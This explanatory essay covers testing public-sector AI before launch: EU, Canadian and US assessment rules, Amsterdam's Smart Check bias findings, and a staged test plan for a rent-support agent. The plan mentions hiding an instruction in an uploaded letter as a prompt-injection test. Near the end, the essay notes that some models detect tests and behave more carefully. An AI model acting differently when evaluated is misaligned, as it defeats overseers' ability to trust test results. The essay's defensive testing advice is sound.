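### What the law requires before launch

Under Article 27 of the EU's AI Act, a welfare agency must assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses a listed high-risk system. It must describe how it will use the system, whom the system could harm, who will supervise it and how people can complain. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 27 Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment Guide*, the agency must notify the market surveillance authority and may combine this assessment with the one that data protection law requires. IAPP's *Rewriting the rules of AI* reports that the 2026 amendments gave organisations more leeway over these assessments.

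An agency can complete all of this on paper, without testing the system. The supplier must test it before sale, against metrics and thresholds chosen in advance. An agency that builds its own agent has both duties.

Canada's federal departments fill in a questionnaire, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*, when they start to design an automated decision system and again before launch. Its 65 risk questions are worth up to 169 points, and the total puts the system on one of four levels. Another 41 questions cover precautions, and a department that earns at least 80% of the points for these can take 15% off the system's risk score. Suppose a benefits agent scores 90 points, or 53% of the maximum, which makes it "high impact". The deduction lowers its score to 76.5 points, or 45%, which makes it "moderate impact". The department can earn that deduction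 by describing its procedures, without measuring how often the agent makes mistakes.

Departments must also choose the lowest-scoring option when they do not know an answer, so on risk questions a system looks safer the less its owners know about it.

Canada does better on openness. According to the Secretariat's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, departments must publish the completed questionnaire, and from the second level upwards they must also get a peer review and publish at least a summary of it before launch. The *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also requires testing before production. However, according to the *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, the Canada Revenue Agency is outside the directive, so these rules do not cover federal tax assessments.

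US federal agencies have the most direct duty to test AI systems. Vought's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), a memo from the White House budget director, requires them to test high-impact AI before deployment, using tests that reflect the results they expect in real use. An agency that cannot inspect the model must query it and observe the answers. Agencies must also compare the system with their existing process, and the assessment must be reviewed by a colleague who did not help develop the system. An official then signs to accept the risk.

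| Rule | Does the agency have to measure behaviour? | Is there a minimum score? | Who sees the assessment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU fundamental rights assessment | No, but the supplier must test | The supplier sets its own | The market surveillance authority |
| Canadian impact assessment | Not for the questionnaire, but the directive requires testing | No | The public |
| US memo on high-impact AI | Yes | No | The official who accepts the risk |

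The US memo replaced one from the Biden administration. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2025) found that the new memo kept most of the earlier structure, including the rule that agencies must stop using non-compliant systems, but gave less priority to bias.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs filled in the required fields for 90 deployed systems and retired or pulled back four others. The Environmental Protection Agency and the Department of Energy relabelled some systems as not high-impact, which exempted those systems from the requirements. Energy's relabelling may have been correct, since its two systems were general office assistants. Several large departments, including Health and Human Services, had not published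 an update.

The memo largely exempts pilots if they are small and short. Amsterdam's experience suggests that pilots deserve some of the closest attention.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Testing stopped Amsterdam from deploying Smart Check, an AI model for choosing which applicants for social assistance to investigate. Caseworkers in the city pass suspicious applications to investigators, who can demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find nothing wrong, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). The city began designing the model in 2019, hoping to investigate fewer people and find a larger share of real errors.

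The model scored each application on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits. Its designers left out gender and nationality, as well as postcodes, which can act as a substitute for ethnicity. They used a type of model whose calculations people can inspect.

The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists a data protection assessment and a human rights assessment. It also describes a process in which one official would check whether a flagged application deserved investigation, another would investigate, and a third would decide. Staff received training on how to use the model's advice. The city's data protection officer, its personal data commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

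In March 2022 the Participation Council, a group of up to 15 benefit recipients and advocates, asked the city to stop. The council considered it disproportionate to profile every applicant when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city removed some variables, including age, and continued.

In 2022 the city tried the model on about eleven months of applications, and investigators re-examined the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. Journalists later ran their own tests with the city's help. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these figures for the original model:

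| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of blameless applicants flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

Non-Dutch applicants fared worse on every measure except the share of flags that were wrong. A model generally cannot equalise all of these measures when one group's applications contain errors more often than another's, so the city had to choose which to equalise. It chose the share of each group's applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted needless investigations to affect each group equally.

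By that measure, people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be affected by a mistake as people with a Western one. The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do, and found that they were biased in the other direction, against Dutch nationals and women. It then adjusted the weight of each past case in the training data, and the gap between nationalities almost disappeared. However, the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew, and the city had not checked for it.

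The live pilot ran from April to August 2023 (accounts differ on the exact dates) and covered nearly 1,600 applications. The journalists found that the bias had reversed. The model was now 22% more likely to flag women wrongly than men, and more likely to flag Dutch nationals wrongly than other people. It also flagged more applications than caseworkers had, and was hardly any better at picking the right ones. The city, however, reports on openresearch.amsterdam that the model seemed to work better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, but that the bias analysis was inconclusive.

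The two accounts of bias may be compatible. Suppose the applicants were 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 80 of the men and 98 of the women. The women's rate would be about 22% higher, but chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. A pilot of this size could give reason to suspect bias without providing enough evidence to confirm it or rule it out.

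Accounts of the pilot's set-up are hard to reconcile. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications as the model, but Lighthouse Reports found that the model had fully replaced the caseworkers' screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. If the model did replace the caseworkers' screening, the pilot could not properly show whether it was better.

The extra flags probably arose because more than half of the cases in the training data had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the score needed for a flag, but that would not have explained why the bias had changed direction.

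In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped the pilot because the city could not rule out that the model discriminated. Members of the project team had wanted about 12 more months. The city council backed the decision the following April. The city estimated that the project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

Stopping Smart Check did not make the process fair, because the city went back to caseworkers it had found to be biased in its own test. Jiahao Chen, a consultant on AI ethics, asked why people hold AI to a higher standard than human staff. It's a reasonable question, but Smart Check had not shown a clear gain to justify the risk.

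Smart Check's good results on old applications did not carry over to new ones. Although Smart Check was a scoring system rather than an agent, its failure is a serious warning for agencies testing agents, whose behaviour is harder to predict.

### A test programme

An agency could test the parent's rent-support agent in seven stages, starting with the safest. The pass marks below are suggestions. The agency should set its own before it sees any results, because afterwards it will be tempted to accept whatever score the agent got.

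| Stage | What testers do | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Legal rule | Lawyers from outside the project compare each rule and worked example with the statute | Every example matches, and no legal objection remains unanswered |
| 2. Closed cases | The agent decides old claims with the records available at the time | With 95% confidence, it wrongly refuses no more claims than officials do |
| 3. Planted records | Testers add invented medical, police and family records that the task does not need | The agent discloses none and opens them in fewer than 1% of cases |
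| 4. Improper requests | Testers mix requests outside the agent's purpose with lawful ones | All improper requests fail, and at least 98% of lawful ones succeed |
| 5. Appeals | Testers correct a fact and search for the old value | No system still uses the old value after one working day |
| 6. Parallel run | The agent processes new claims, but only officials' decisions take effect | It meets the closed-case standard for every group tested |
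| 7. Staged launch | The agent handles 1% of real claims, then 10%, then more | It triggers no stopping rule for three months at each step |

The legal check has to come first because the other stages don't test whether the rule itself is lawful. An agent that averaged incomes as Robodebt did would pass all of those stages if the testers also used averaging to work out the expected answers. The lawyers should therefore start from the statute and tribunal decisions instead of the project team's summary.

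The original decision in a closed case is a poor answer key because it may have been wrong. Two experienced officials should decide each claim again without seeing the original decision or each other's answer, and a third should settle any disagreement. The test set should include claims where a tribunal corrected the original decision. The agent should attempt each claim several times because its answers may vary. These claims are citizen records, so the agency needs a legal basis for reusing them as tests and should not let the supplier keep copies.

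Each planted record should contain a unique detail, such as an invented illness, so that testers can search for it in letters, notes and logs. They should also count what the agent reads, as in PrivacyPeek. Running this stage with the permit system on and then off would show whether the agent behaves well only when permits block it. Such an agent may still be acceptable, but the agency would know that a faulty permit could expose a lot of information.

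Improper test requests should resemble ordinary work. A manager might ask for a list of claimants who seem to have an undeclared partner, or a caseworker might ask about a neighbour. Testers can also hide an instruction in an uploaded letter, or deny the agent access to a health record and check whether it infers the same information from tax and parking data. The test should include lawful requests too, so that an agent cannot pass by refusing everything.

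Testers could simulate an appeal by correcting the parent's wage and then submitting a new claim for the same family. If the agent refuses the claim because of an old note about high earnings, the correction did not reach every record the agent uses. Testers should also show people from outside the agency refusal letters that contain a deliberate mistake. If fewer than eight in ten can find the mistake and say how they would challenge it, the agency should rewrite the letter.

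During the parallel run, officials should not see the agent's answers. Independent reviewers should examine the claims on which the agent and the officials disagree, plus a random sample of those on which they agree, because they can both make the same mistake. This stage comes closest to real work without putting anybody's payment at risk. However, because claimants do not receive the agent's letters and officials do not see its answers, the parallel run cannot show how claimants would respond to the letters or whether officials would follow the agent's bad advice.

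The staged launch needs a stopping rule that leaves little room for argument. Suppose the agency tolerates a 1% error rate among the agent's refusals, audits 300 refusals a week and pauses the agent if it finds eight or more mistakes. At a 1% error rate, the audit would find three mistakes a week on average and cause a false alarm about once in 84 weeks. If the rate rose to 4%, the audit would trigger a pause in the first week about 91% of the time. Some events should stop the agent immediately, such as sending a parent's address to a violent former partner. An official outside the project should have the power to stop the agent, because the project team will nearly always want more time.

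### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the agent completes 3,000 independent tests without disclosing anything improperly. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 0.1%. The result therefore rules out rates above roughly 0.1% with 95% confidence, but a rate just below that is still possible. In a service that handles 2 million cases, a 0.1% failure rate would mean improper disclosures in 2,000 of them.

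For other sample sizes, dividing three by the number of clean tests gives a good approximation:

| Tests without a failure | Highest rate still plausible | People affected in 2 million cases |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 20,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 2,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 200 |

The true rate may be far lower, even zero. But one failure in 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%, or 3,200 people.

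The calculation assumes that the tests are independent, which they often are not. Researchers commonly write a small number of cases and generate variations by changing names and amounts. If 3,000 tests come from 100 original cases, and all variations of a case tend to pass or fail together, the agency has learned little more than it would from 100 tests. The failure rate could then plausibly be as high as 3%, or nearly 60,000 people.

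A random sample also contains few people from rare groups. If 1% of claimants have wages from abroad, a sample of 3,000 would include about 30 of them, and 30 clean results leave a failure rate of up to 9.5% plausible. This group would include 20,000 of the 2 million, so the agent could fail 1,900 of them without any failure appearing in the tests. The agency would need 300 clean tests of this group alone to bring the plausible failure rate down to at most 1%. It should choose which groups to test by what could confuse the agent as well as by legally protected characteristics, since Amsterdam missed the effect on parents by not checking for one.

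Staff time limits the number of tests at some stages. Software can score a planted-record test, so 30,000 of them are feasible. But if two officials each spend half an hour on every closed claim, 3,000 claims take 3,000 hours, or nearly two years of one person's work. That seems a modest amount of work for a service with 2 million cases.

When the supplier updates the language model, the agency no longer has evidence about the system it is using. The new model may be better on average and still fail on cases that the old one handled correctly. Vought requires agencies to plan for reassessment after significant modifications, and Canada requires a new questionnaire. A contract that keeps the old version available until the new one has passed is safer. Changes to the agent's instructions, tools or permits should also trigger new tests, though a small change may not need all seven stages.

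If the agency keeps correcting failures and rerunning the same 3,000 tests until they all pass, the result mostly shows that it has fixed those 3,000 cases. It needs fresh cases for the final run. Some language models can also detect a test and may behave more carefully than on a real claim. The parallel run reduces this risk because it uses real claims.

### What tests cannot settle

An agent can pass every stage of testing under one minister and then be given a savings target by the next. The tests would have measured how it behaves under its original instructions, not whether officials will resist pressure to change them. If the launch approval lapsed whenever the instructions changed, someone would have to sign for the new ones, but this would not stop a government determined to make the change.

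An agent's purpose can also change after launch without any change to the agent itself. An agent that checks addresses for rent support could also check them for immigration enforcement if a later law or agreement allowed it. The original tests would still be technically valid, but they would not be relevant to the new use.

A stopping rule based on appeals or complaints misses people who never complain. Random audits can find wrongful refusals among them, but finding people the process discouraged from applying takes a survey or outreach by people claimants trust.

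Some objections do not concern error rates. The Participation Council thought that profiling every applicant was disproportionate, an objection that greater accuracy would not have resolved. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, asked why it did not build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to assistance but had not applied. Elected representatives should settle such questions before the agency pays for any tests. Amsterdam's council members heard about Smart Check only in the month the pilot was due to start.

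### Who should test, and what they should publish

The project team knows the system best, so it can run the early tests. But it also has the most to lose from a bad result, so someone else should choose and score the final cases. The internal reviewer that the US memo requires is better than nothing, but may find it hard to block a project that the head of the agency wants.

Outsiders usually cannot get the data for testing, because benefit files are too sensitive to hand over. Lighthouse Reports got around this by having its journalists design tests that Amsterdam ran on its own records, returning only totals for each group. The journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results. An audit office or data protection authority could use the same arrangement and send staff to watch the tests run, which would remove much of the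 need for trust.

Publication can fall short, as it has in the UK. Since 2024, central government departments there have had to publish a record of each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or deals with people directly. The form covers the tool's purpose, its data and human oversight. It also has a field for the model's performance, but departments decide what evidence to include, and they may withhold details that could help fraudsters. By January 2025 there were only 33 records, according to parliament's Public Accounts Committee.

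Some of the most useful evidence became public through freedom of information law. The Department for Work and Pensions had tested a model that selects which claims for advances of Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit, to check for fraud. The test found differences in outcome by age, disability and nationality, among other characteristics. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, obtained the analysis, and the public learned of it in December 2024. The department argued that a human makes the final decision, but that is a weak answer if nobody knows how often that person overrules the model.

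Published records can also become outdated. The Dutch Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but its entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at choosing applications and fairer to almost every group, which is what the city expected before the pilot. The entry does not include the city's reasons for stopping.

A useful test record for the rent-support agent would state the model version, the date, who ran the tests, and the number of tests and failures at each stage and for each group. It would also give the officials' error rate on the same claims. The agency should publish failed trials as well as successful ones, since another agency may be about to buy the same product. It should keep the test cases secret, because a supplier could train its next model on them, which would make the next results meaningless.
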